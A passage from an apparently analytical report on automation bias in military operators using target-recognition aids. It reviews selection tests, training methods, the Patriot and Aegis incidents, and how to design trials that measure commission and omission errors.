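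A service also cannot add the correlations together. If scores on the spatial and working memory tests correlate at 0.5, using both tests would raise the validity only from 0.52 to about 0.56. Brady and colleagues also found no studies that related general intelligence to performance with automation, so their results don't show how much a spatial test would add to the general ability tests that recruits already take.

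The personality results are less certain. The plausible range for the correlation between conscientiousness and performance runs from 0.08 to 0.42, and in studies of multitasking the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Many of the studies used very short personality questionnaires, which probably makes the relationships look weaker than they are. The correlation between proneness to boredom and performance (+0.31) seems to have the wrong sign, because the text explains it by saying that bored people stop paying attention, which implies that they should do worse.

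### Tests the services already use

The American military services already test several of these abilities, especially in candidates for flying jobs. According to *Process-based measures in high-stakes testing* (Coyne, Jamison and colleagues, 2025), about 6,000 people a year take the Navy's Aviation Selection Test Battery, and the Navy trains about 1,100 pilots a year. The battery covers mathematics, reading, mechanics and aviation knowledge, and includes computer tests of attention, coordination and spatial ability.

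The Navy adopted its main spatial test, the Direction Orientation Task, from the Air Force in 2013, and the Air Force still uses it. The candidate sees an aircraft's heading on a map and a camera view of a building with a parking lot on each side, and must identify a particular lot, such as the southern one. In September 2023 the Navy added a terrain test, in which candidates work out an aircraft's heading by comparing a map with a rotated image of the same ground. The Army gives its aviation applicants a test from the Second World War, in which they match the view from a cockpit to the position of the aircraft.

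Enlisted recruits take a different battery, the ASVAB, which mostly tests acquired knowledge but includes a spatial test called Assembling Objects. The National Academies' *Spatial Abilities* concluded that adding spatial tests to general ability tests can improve predictions of important military outcomes. It expressed less confidence that Assembling Objects was the best spatial test for the purpose.

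Since gunners with a target recognition aid need similar skills, a service could start by checking whether scores it already holds predict commission and omission errors. That would cost much less than developing a new test.

### What newer attention tests add

A new test is worth the time only if it improves on the existing ones. In *Attention Control Measures Improve the Prediction of Performance in Navy Trainees*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) examined whether three timed attention tests did so for 490 sailors and Marines: 119 trainee air traffic controllers, 293 student pilots and 78 student flight officers, who navigate but do not fly the aircraft. The most successful test was selective visual arrays, in which red and blue rectangles appear for a quarter of a second. The person must remember only the rectangles of one color and then judge whether one of them has turned.

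Air traffic control is a good place to try this, because trainees must follow several streams of information at once and many fail. About a quarter of the 119 trainees studied by Burgoyne and colleagues dropped out for academic reasons. The researchers report that attentional control accounted for 9.1% of the variation in how often trainees had to repeat part of the course, beyond what was explained by the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the mathematics and verbal part of the ASVAB. That test accounted for 5.2% beyond what attentional control explained.

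The 9.1% is probably too high, because it seems to come from comparing different groups of trainees. Together, the attention tests and the qualification test explained 15.6% of the variation among the 56 trainees with complete scores. The 9.1% is that figure minus the 6.5% that the qualification test alone explained among 115 trainees. Among the same 56 trainees, the qualification test alone explained 8.4%, so the attention tests added only about 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The same correction lowers the result for flight officers' initial classroom training from 11.8% to 7.7%, which was also not significant.

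The attention tests significantly improved predictions of which air traffic trainees would drop out. Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, which for 56 people means 46 correct predictions instead of 43. Among the student pilots, none of the new tests significantly predicted training results. That sample was large enough to detect a moderate gain, so the result is evidence against a gain of that size.

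Shorter attention tests have done better with flight students. In *Evaluation of New Measures of Spatial Ability and Attention Control*, Coyne, Draheim and colleagues (2024) gave 114 of them the terrain test and three attention tests that together took less than nine minutes. The Navy's existing academic score explained 24% of the variation in their ground-school grades, and adding the new tests raised this to 28%. The improvement came from the attention tests, since the terrain test added nothing significant of its own. Neither the academic score nor the new tests predicted which students would drop out, but only 12 did.

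Coyne and colleagues repeated some of this with 307 students in a 2025 study. Scores on one of the short attention tests correlated at 0.29 with ground-school grades and 0.25 with later flying grades.

Burgoyne and colleagues cite an estimate that raising the validity of selection tests by just 0.02 would prevent 15 failures among every 1,000 air traffic trainees and save the Navy $1.5 million. But in *Predicting Attrition and Performance in Navy and Marine Corps Air Traffic Control*, a model that combined cognitive tests with ASVAB scores correctly classified 92% of the trainees who succeeded and only 23% of those who failed. A service that wants to keep error-prone gunners away from weapons needs a model that identifies a high proportion of the people who would fail.

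Training grades are also a very indirect measure of how often operators mislabel objects. *Attention Control Predicts Operational Errors in Expeditionary Robotics Warfare Operators* (Schrom, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring such mistakes. It followed 65 operators of underwater drones through a five-day exercise, where their work included labelling objects in the drones' data, for example as a mine or a natural feature. Operators with better attention scores made fewer errors when analysing the data (a correlation of −0.34), and across the six platoons the correlation was −0.81.

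Those numbers are based on three errors. Nobody recorded who made them, so Schrom and colleagues counted each error against everyone in the platoon who was awake at the time. Once they allowed for differences between platoons, the effect was no longer significant. People who did well on one of the attention tests also had more planning errors. The study is a sensible start, and the researchers planned to collect more data, but a service shouldn't base a cut-off on it.

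### What a given validity achieves

A service can estimate the test's validity for its own gunners by testing all of them, keeping the scores from whoever makes assignments, and counting the errors the gunners make with the aid some months later. It would need about 85 gunners to have an 80% chance of detecting a validity of 0.3, and nearly 800 for a validity of 0.1. Low reliability of the bias score raises both numbers.

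To estimate how much such a validity would help, we assume that 18% of candidates are error-prone, meaning that they would follow more wrong advice than the service can accept. We also assume that proneness to error (the "liability") is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so error-prone candidates are those with a liability above 0.92. The service accepts the half of candidates with the best test scores.

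If v is the test's validity, L a candidate's liability and c the cut-off in standard deviations above the average score, then:

**chance of passing = Φ[(−c − vL) / √(1 − v²)]**

Here Φ converts a position on the normal curve into the share of people below it. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Accepting the top half means that c = 0. With a validity of 0.3, a typical error-prone candidate (L = 1.46) has a 32% chance of passing.
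2. Averaged over all the error-prone candidates, the chance is 32.5%. Without a useful test it would be 50%.
3. Error-prone candidates who pass therefore make up 0.18 × 0.325 = 5.85% of all candidates. Since half of all candidates pass, they are 5.85 / 50, or about 12%, of those accepted.

With a validity of 0.1, the same steps give about 16%. A stricter cut-off lowers the share further:

| Candidates accepted | Error-prone share, validity 0.1 | Error-prone share, validity 0.3 |
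|---|---|---|
| Best 80% | 17% | 15% |
| Best 50% | 16% | 12% |
| Best 20% | 14% | 8% |

Reducing the share of error-prone gunners from 18% to 12% is worthwhile, but of 1,000 candidates, 500 would fail the test, and about 380 of those would have made acceptable gunners. With the strictest cut-off in the table, a unit that needed 200 gunners would have to test 1,000 people, instead of the 400 needed when half pass, and about 17 of the 200 would still be error-prone. If the test's validity were only 0.1, even rejecting four in five candidates would reduce the problem only slightly.

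Which row and column apply depends partly on policy. The Navy and the Marine Corps use the same aviation battery, but the Navy requires its pilots to score at least 4 on the academic score and 5 on the flight score, both out of 9, while the Marine Corps requires 5 and 6. The choice also depends on the test's validity, which nobody knows for automation bias. A test with a validity of 0.3 would predict automation bias about as well as the better attention tests predict training grades. Drzakowski's complacency questionnaire, which correlated at −0.06 with rejecting wrong advice, would fall below even the lower-validity column.

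### Candidates who have already passed a test

A test that works well among the general public may look weak among soldiers, because the services have already turned away many low scorers. If u is the standard deviation of scores among the people who remain, divided by the standard deviation in the original population, then:

**validity after screening = vu / √(1 − v² + v²u²)**

Screening applicants with a test can greatly reduce the test's measured correlation with later performance, as it did among Burgoyne and colleagues' air traffic trainees. The trainees' scores on the qualification test had a standard deviation of 11.6, against 29.2 in a national sample of young people, a ratio (u) of about 0.40. The test's correlation with repeated courses had an absolute value of 0.26 among the trainees. After correction for screening it was 0.56, higher than the best attention test's 0.47. The trainees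 had been selected partly on the qualification test and not on the new attention tests, so the uncorrected comparison favored the attention tests.

The right figure depends on who the candidates are. An officer choosing among serving gunners should use the uncorrected figure, since only those gunners are available. A recruiter drawing on the wider population should use a figure closer to the corrected one, though perhaps not the fully corrected figure, because the national sample includes many people who would never apply.

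The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate validity among soldiers from research on students. Suppose attentional control predicts automation bias at 0.3 among students, but soldiers' scores vary only 70% as much. The validity among soldiers would be about 0.21, and if the top half were accepted, about 13% of those accepted would be error-prone instead of 12%.

### When the aid changes

A larger danger is that the correlation changes sign. In Chen and Terrence's gunner experiment, people with high self-rated attentional control did better with a miss-prone aid and worse with a false-alarm-prone one. If a service accepted the top half of candidates on a trait with a validity of 0.3, and a new aid changed that validity to −0.3, the error-prone share would rise to about 24%, higher than if the service had selected at random.

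The experiment was small, and such a complete reversal is an extreme case. But smaller shifts are likely, because software updates can change an aid's accuracy and its mix of errors, sometimes several times during one gunner's posting. Brady and colleagues expect the validity of a trust questionnaire, for example, to depend on how reliable the automation is. Wary operators suit a poor aid but may reject too much of a good aid's advice.

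This is a reason to select on abilities that should help with any aid, such as skill at identifying vehicles, and to be cautious about selecting on attitudes and habits that suit only one aid. A service that selects on a habit should recheck that habit's validity after each major update to the aid. It could also use the scores to match gunners to aids, without rejecting anyone.

### Practice and faking

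Selection research usually tests volunteers who have nothing to gain from a high score, whereas applicants have a reason to exaggerate. They can inflate a self-rating of attentional control as easily as a claim about gaming. Brady and colleagues add that researchers have no validated measure of gaming experience and no agreed definition of an action game.

Faking does the most damage when the cut-off is strict. If 250 of 1,000 applicants give the best possible answer to every question and the service has 200 places, all 200 will go to people with perfect scores. If those people are no less error-prone than the rest, 18% of the new gunners will be error-prone, the same share as without the questionnaire.

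Timed tests avoid this problem, but people can practice for them. The Direction Orientation Task has only 48 questions, every applicant sees all of them, and practice versions are available online. Applicants can also answer using arithmetic, without imagining anything. If the aircraft is heading 120 degrees and the question is about the southern lot, at 180 degrees, they can subtract 120 from 180 and look 60 degrees clockwise from the top of the picture. According to *Limitations of current spatial ability testing for military aviators* (2022), 22% of Navy applicants over six years got at least 90% of the questions right, and scores rose after the test's introduction.

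The task predicted flight training results when it was new, but official scores did not predict training grades among the 307 flight students Coyne and colleagues studied. When the students repeated the task in the laboratory, their new scores did predict grades and had almost no correlation (0.03) with their official scores. Coyne and colleagues attribute the difference to practice and shortcuts, which the students may have forgotten by the time of the study. Selection probably contributed too, since accepted students' official scores were bunched near the top.

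A replacement test may soon become familiar to applicants. An unofficial app offered a practice version of the terrain test within three weeks of the Navy introducing it. The terrain test is at least harder to prepare for, because the Navy can keep making new maps and nobody has found an arithmetical shortcut. In the same study, the cockpit-view test, which the Navy had dropped in 2013, predicted students' later flying grades better than any other test (0.35). This may be because Navy applicants no longer had a reason to practice it.

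Anyone judging a selection program should ask where its validity figure came from. A figure from volunteers who had never seen the test may be far too high for applicants who have practiced for a month. A service should calculate validity from the official scores of real applicants and repeat the calculation every few years.

### Whom the cut-off excludes

Among enlisted Navy personnel who took the ASVAB between 2014 and 2022, 52% of men but only 31% of women scored high enough to qualify for air traffic control. The figures by race were 58% for white sailors and 25% for African American sailors. American civilian employers generally have to justify a test when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's, and both gaps here are much wider than that. The armed forces have more legal leeway, but they still lose capable people if the test excludes them for reasons unrelated to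 the job.

Adding a test can widen or narrow the gap. Burgoyne and colleagues compared men with women among the flight students, and white trainees with Black, Hawaiian and American Indian trainees in all three groups. The table gives the score differences in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that men or white trainees scored higher.

| Test | Men and women | White and nonwhite trainees |
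|---|---|---|
| Navy pilot flight score | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Navy academic score | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Antisaccade (attention) | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Sustained attention | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Selective visual arrays (attention) | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Mental counters (working memory) | 0.24 | 0.67 |

There were few women and nonwhite trainees, and all had already passed a selection test, so differences among applicants could be larger or smaller. Still, attention tests vary too much to be called fair or unfair as a group. Encouragingly, selective visual arrays, the best predictor among air traffic trainees, also showed some of the smallest differences.

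A stricter cut-off makes any difference between groups matter more. With a gap of 0.67 standard deviations, a cut-off that half of men pass would admit about 25% of women. A cut-off that a fifth of men pass would admit only 6% or 7% of women, a third of the men's rate. With a gap of 0.12, the same two cut-offs would admit about 45% and 17% of women.

Spatial tests need particular care because men outscore women on some of them. The National Academies committee notes that the gap varies with the kind of test, so a service should compare several and, if they predict errors equally well, prefer the one with the smallest gap. Setting a minimum or maximum level of gaming experience would be harder to defend, because a minimum would exclude many women and there is little evidence that gamers overtrust automation.

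### Testing the behavior directly

A service could give candidates an aid that is sometimes wrong and watch what they do, instead of looking for a trait that predicts automation bias. Aviation psychologists in Germany have worked on something similar. Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators* that future operators will have to notice a system's errors in time and take over when automation fails, and that selection should test for this. Brady and colleagues also see promise in tests of monitoring and multitasking because these tests resemble the job, but they found little research that had compared test results with performance with autonomous systems.

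Such a test could beat a questionnaire without being very stable. Karvelis and colleagues found retest correlations below 0.5 for people's tendency to follow advice. If the retest correlation for gunners were 0.4, and the first test predicted later behavior equally well, accepting only the top-scoring half would reduce the share of error-prone gunners from 18% to about 10%.

The disadvantage is that candidates must be able to identify vehicles before anyone can tell whether they followed a wrong label out of bias or ignorance. That puts the test near the end of training, when rejecting someone is most expensive. Candidates would also soon hear that the test contains wrong labels, and some would reject every label to be safe. Scoring their responses to correct labels as well as wrong ones would catch them, and new images would at least stop candidates from memorizing the answers. A service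 could use the results mainly to decide who works with which aid and who needs more practice, and turn away only those who do badly on two separate days.

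## Training operators and crews

A service that rejects few candidates has to train those it accepts. It can choose among six training methods, each aimed at a different cause of automation bias.

| Method | What the trainee gets | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the aid | Facts about how the software works and where it fails | Knowing which labels to doubt |
| Warning about bias | A description of commission and omission errors | Willingness to question a label |
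| Exposure to failures | Practice with an aid that makes mistakes | Expecting the aid to fail |
| Practicing verification | Drills in comparing labels with other evidence | Speed and skill in checking |
| Feedback | A record of the right and wrong advice the trainee followed | Awareness of one's own habits |
| Accountability | A duty to justify decisions to somebody | Effort put into checking |

The main experiments on these methods used students and simple simulations, and most tested people within hours of training them.

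### Explanations and warnings

Knowing that an aid makes mistakes gives little protection against automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives more detail on the flight-simulator experiment with 80 students. Those with the aid knew that its directives could be wrong but that their gauges and map never were. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 directives that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82% of its directives were correct when 94% were.

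In a second experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of training. The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events.

| Instructions during training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check them | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check them, and people tend to make these two kinds of error | 2.59 (43%) |

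The warning about bias worked best, and it would take only a few minutes to give. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen made no significant difference.

The evidence for the warning is weaker than the published statistics suggest. The report gives F(2,72) = 12.80 for the effect of training, but the averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 3.8 if each kind of training had 32 individuals or pairs, which is still significant (p of about 0.03). By the same figures, the warned group clearly did better than the first group, but its lead over the group that had to check could easily be due to chance. The warning's true benefit over ordinary training could be between a third of an error and about two errors out of six.

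None of the instructions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Plausibly, operators are reminded to check the aid when it gives a directive, but not when it stays silent. Skitka does not report whether the warned students rejected more of the correct directives, so some of the improvement may have come from a general reluctance to follow the aid.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned how AI works by playing the role of a language model in training. They rated their own AI literacy about 0.6 standard deviations higher than did 133 people who did not do the exercise. But Fernandes and colleagues found that people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their own performance more, so a gunnery school shouldn't treat a higher literacy score as evidence of fewer commission errors.

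Raees and Papangelis note that attaching an explanation to each piece of advice helps people understand the advice but has often increased over-reliance. A gunner probably needs something more specific, such as a list of the conditions in which their aid mislabels vehicles, with examples of each.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures works better than hearing about them. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system and analyzed the results of 23. An aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The students could check its diagnoses by calling up tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings, but they also had two other tasks.

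All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, it worked perfectly for half of them but failed to announce two of the ten faults for the rest, whom the experimenter told which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and shown missed faults |
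|---|---|---|
| Omission error at the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Omission error at the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Commission error at the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference at the first missed fault is large enough to take seriously despite the tiny sample. The percentages match 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, which leaves two of the 23 students unaccounted for. Students who had seen the aid miss faults also called up more information while it was silent, about 19 items a minute compared with 14.

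The warned students nearly caught up after the aid failed during the test. Operators may therefore learn the same lesson on the job as in training, but a gunner would learn it there only after missing an enemy vehicle.

The lesson did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the reverse pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Training needs to include both wrong diagnoses and missed detections, because a gunner who has practiced only with mislabeled trucks may still stop searching when the aid shows no boxes.

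The effects of exposure may also fade or change with time. In another process-control experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a three-hour test a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis. Training led the groups to trust the aid to different degrees, but these differences disappeared during the test.

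Training may need to include only a few automation failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether this was its first or second failure, and found that failures had stronger effects than good experiences. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reached a similar conclusion in two experiments.

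Practice with planted failures can easily make trainees trust an aid too little. Suppose a gunner correctly expects an aid to be right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from seeing 20 labels. If the gunner then sees 50 practice labels of which only 70% are right, a fair estimate of the aid's accuracy falls to about 76%. A gunner who is right 77% of the time alone would then have reason to prefer their own answers, even though the real aid is more accurate. Instructors can plant as many failures as they like if they tell trainees that the practice aid is worse than the real one and finish with a block of images at the real error rate.

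### Practicing the check and reviewing the results

On the first nine faults in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the students who later caught the wrong diagnosis looked at 89% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 49% for those who later made the commission error. This correlation doesn't prove that training the second group to check more readings would have helped, but it suggests that verification is a skill to practice in training.

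About one in five of those who made the error had looked at every reading that contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. They needed practice in recognizing contradictions and deciding which source to believe, because a rule such as "always look at the map" would not have prevented their error. For gunners, an instructor could freeze the image after each label and ask which features of the outline support the label, which count against it, and what the map shows at that spot.

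Repeated practice matters because operators have to check automated output while doing other work. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Drills can make checking quicker, but they can't remove the extra effort when overruling a label takes four menu clicks and accepting it takes one.

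Feedback is the least tested of the six methods. Bahner and colleagues gave it only together with missed faults, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Neither they nor Drzakowski, who used false scores, told people how often they had followed right and wrong advice.

A gunner's overall score is also poor feedback after a short exercise, because with only five usable wrong labels it is mostly noise. Reviewing individual images is more informative. The instructor can show a label the gunner should have rejected and point to the evidence, then do the same with a correct label the gunner rejected. Reviewing only the wrongly accepted labels would teach every gunner to be more suspicious, including those who already reject too many.

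### Making people accountable

In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors. Among 39 students, this feeling correlated at 0.66 with commission errors and 0.44 with omission errors, making it one of the attitudes most strongly correlated with automation bias in this field. But the students were asked about the feeling after the task, so those who had followed the aid may simply have described what they had done.

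Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. However, Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to make professional pilots accountable. Professionals may already feel accountable, in which case an experiment would add little.

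What operators are held accountable for probably matters more than whether they are held accountable. A cell chief who asks analysts only how many targets they processed gives them a reason to accept labels quickly. One who investigates every strike on a friendly vehicle, but never a missed enemy, gives them a reason to reject good advice. Chiefs would do better to review a random sample of decisions, including ones that turned out well, and ask what evidence the operator looked at. Operators also need enough time to look at the evidence, or the review will only result in blame.

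### Whether trained people and experts remain biased

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or instruction does not prevent it. The experiments on training are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the group that Skitka warned followed 43% of the wrong directives.

Radiologists are a good test of expertise because reading images is their profession. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

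| Experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, but they still lost 37 percentage points. The table does not show how they would have rated the same images unaided, so part of that loss could come from the absence of good advice.

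*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant recent trial of people with AI training. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

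Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so those with flawed recommendations did not avoid the errors by not using it.

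The trial shows that doctors were still vulnerable after 20 hours of instruction, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Nobody worked without AI either, so some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping the other group rather than from flawed recommendations misleading the doctors who received them.

None of these experiments tested a military course, and the West Point study had no untrained cadets for comparison.

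### Fitting the training to the person

Operators who err in different ways should get different training. A gunner who follows nearly all of an automated aid's advice, right or wrong, should practice checking it. A gunner who rejects nearly all of it should watch the aid label a hundred vehicles, with the correct label revealed each time, and then compare their own unaided score with the aid's.

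There is little direct evidence for tailoring training to individual operators. In the main training experiments, everyone in a group received the same training, and Raees and Papangelis list measures that account for personal traits and real-time behavior as future work. In Clare's experiment with gamers, the same message appeared to affect people differently, but the groups were far too small to base a course on.

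In Skitka's results, the students who had to check every directive varied more in their commission errors than the other groups did, with a standard deviation of 2.12 compared with 1.61 for ordinary training. Perhaps some obeyed the instruction and others ignored it, but chance could also explain the difference. Nobody recorded the traits of those who obeyed.

A service that tries matched training should sort gunners by how they respond to right and wrong advice, since traits such as trust propensity predict this too weakly. However, sorting them on a single test is risky. If scores on two occasions correlate at 0.5, the most biased fifth of gunners on the first test will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean on that test and only 0.7 on the second, without any training. An instructor who sent that fifth on a course and retested them would see their average move halfway back to the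 mean even if the course had no effect, and might credit the course.

To find out whether matching training to the gunner works, the service would have to give some over-reliant gunners verification practice and others the accuracy demonstration, and do the same with under-reliant gunners. Showing that the best course differs between the two groups takes about four times as many people as showing an equally large overall difference between the courses. Until someone runs this test, the cheapest option is to give everyone both kinds of training and let instructors adjust the proportions.

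### Whether a second person catches the error

In Skitka's second experiment, pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as individuals, although two independent checkers should do much better than one. On average, people followed 54% of the 6 wrong directives. If each member of a pair had judged the directives independently, and either could have stopped the error, pairs would have followed only about 29%, or fewer than 2. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

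The second student had limited ability to check the first, though, because only the pilot pressed the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve while helping to watch the screen. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching for brief flashes on a screen. A companion NASA study found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

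A vehicle commander who looks at the same box as the gunner and hears the gunner call out "hostile" is in much the same position as that co-pilot. To give a real second opinion, the commander would have to identify the vehicle before seeing the label or hearing the gunner's answer. This would take too long to do for every target, but a crew could reserve it for shots near friendly positions. Crews would also have to practice disagreeing, because a junior gunner may be as reluctant to contradict the commander as to contradict the aid. Neither of the two-person experiments tested this arrangement.

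### Patriot and Aegis

How an armed force organizes its crews may matter more than who is in them. Kahn and colleagues argue this in a Georgetown University report that compares the Army's Patriot air defense system with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can detect, identify and engage aircraft and missiles, and both have a mode in which they fire automatically unless someone stops them. The Army and Navy used these similar systems very differently.

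| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of operating | Automatic mode, the default in 2002 guidance | Human decisions, even with automatic modes available |
| Training | Criticized for "rote drills" | Emphasized that equipment can fail and that sailors are responsible |
| Identifying a contact | Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors, able to do the work manually |
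| Accident | Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 | Iranian airliner shot down in 1988 |

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of the Patriot incidents that year, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed its wrong identification. A crew that has learned to confirm all of the system's identifications adds little protection, even if its members score well on tests of attention or spatial ability.

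Teaching operators to doubt automation has limits, since the crew of the USS *Vincennes* overlooked correct information from Aegis. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. It advised crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not respond, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Operators who doubt a machine still have to decide what to do, and the manual's instruction for urgent cases was dangerous for anyone whose transponder had failed.

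The comparison is suggestive, but too much else differed between the two cases. Patriot crews in 2003 were watching for missiles among thousands of friendly flights. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days. If Patriot had detected every missile but mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for an enemy, 41 of its 50 alerts would have been false. Better training could have taught crews to expect mostly false alerts, but even the most skeptical crew would have had a much harder job than one facing mostly real threats.

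Machine failures also contributed to these accidents. In a 2017 report, CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes the Patriot shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It also describes the 2017 collision between the USS *John McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

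After a system enters service, a commander can still change its default mode, the number of people who must agree before firing, and what crews practice. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI weapons, is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by then. But the paper is right that training can't supply evidence that the display doesn't show.

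Nobody measured the traits of the Patriot and Aegis crews, so the comparison can't establish how much organization matters relative to individual differences. But it gives a service good reason to look at its rules before blaming an operator. If two battalions have similar recruits and the same aid, but most gunners in one follow the aid's wrong labels and few in the other do, the first battalion's procedures are the most likely cause.

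### Testing a training program

A service can find out whether its own course works with a fairly small experiment:

1. Randomly assign gunners to the new course or to ordinary gunnery practice of the same length. If crews train together, assign whole crews.
2. Test everyone on images with planted wrong labels, and on a separate set in which the aid leaves some targets unmarked.
3. Count the wrong advice followed, the right advice rejected and the unmarked targets missed.
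4. Repeat the test a few months later with new images.

The doctors' trial is a useful model for parts of a military trial. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), specified deliberate errors in the advice and reviewers who did not know which doctors had received the errors. A military trial should add an untrained group, which the doctors' trial lacked.

The number of trials depends on the size of the improvement. If p₁ is the share of wrong advice that untrained gunners follow and p₂ is the share that trained gunners follow, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about this many independent trials in each group:

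**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

For a fall from 18% to 8%, about the gap between civilians and cadets in the West Point study, n is roughly 175. Trials from the same gunner are not independent, because someone who follows one wrong label is likelier to follow the next. If each gunner contributes m usable trials, and any two of them correlate at r, the total rises to:

**trials per group = n × [1 + (m − 1)r]**

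The table uses r = 0.1.

| Usable wrong labels per gunner | Trials per group | Gunners per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 175 |
| 5 | 245 | 49 |
| 20 | About 510 | 26 |
| 80 | About 1,560 | 20 |

Twenty usable wrong labels per gunner is a sensible compromise, since a test four times as long would reduce each group by only six gunners. If a third of the gunners will move to other posts before the retest, the service should start with 39 in each group. Assigning whole crews requires still more gunners, because crew members pick up each other's habits.

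Counting only commission errors would make a course that teaches gunners to ignore the aid look like a success. A course that teaches them to follow it more often can also look like a success if we count only appropriate decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when people saw more detailed advice with explanations. They had become more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

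A course that teaches gunners to reject wrong advice can lose its benefit if they also start rejecting slightly more correct advice. For example, if gunners judge 1,000 images with a 90% accurate aid, and their own first answers are correct 77% of the time, the aid will contradict about 77 correct answers with wrong labels and about 207 wrong answers with correct labels. Cutting the share of wrong advice they follow from 18% to 8% prevents about eight errors. If the course also makes them reject an extra 4% of the correct advice, it adds about eight errors back.

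An experiment with 26 gunners per group could not reliably detect such a small rise in rejected advice. That would take nearly 200 per group. But 26 per group is enough if following wrong advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The course would then do more harm than good only if it made gunners reject about an additional third of all right advice, and the smaller experiment would easily detect a rise that large.

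The retest should also include failures that the course did not cover. If gunners practiced with trucks that the aid mislabeled as tanks, the new images should include friendly tanks labeled as hostile and enemy vehicles with no label. Gunners who improve only on trucks have learned to spot one fault in one aid, and the next software update may fix that fault.
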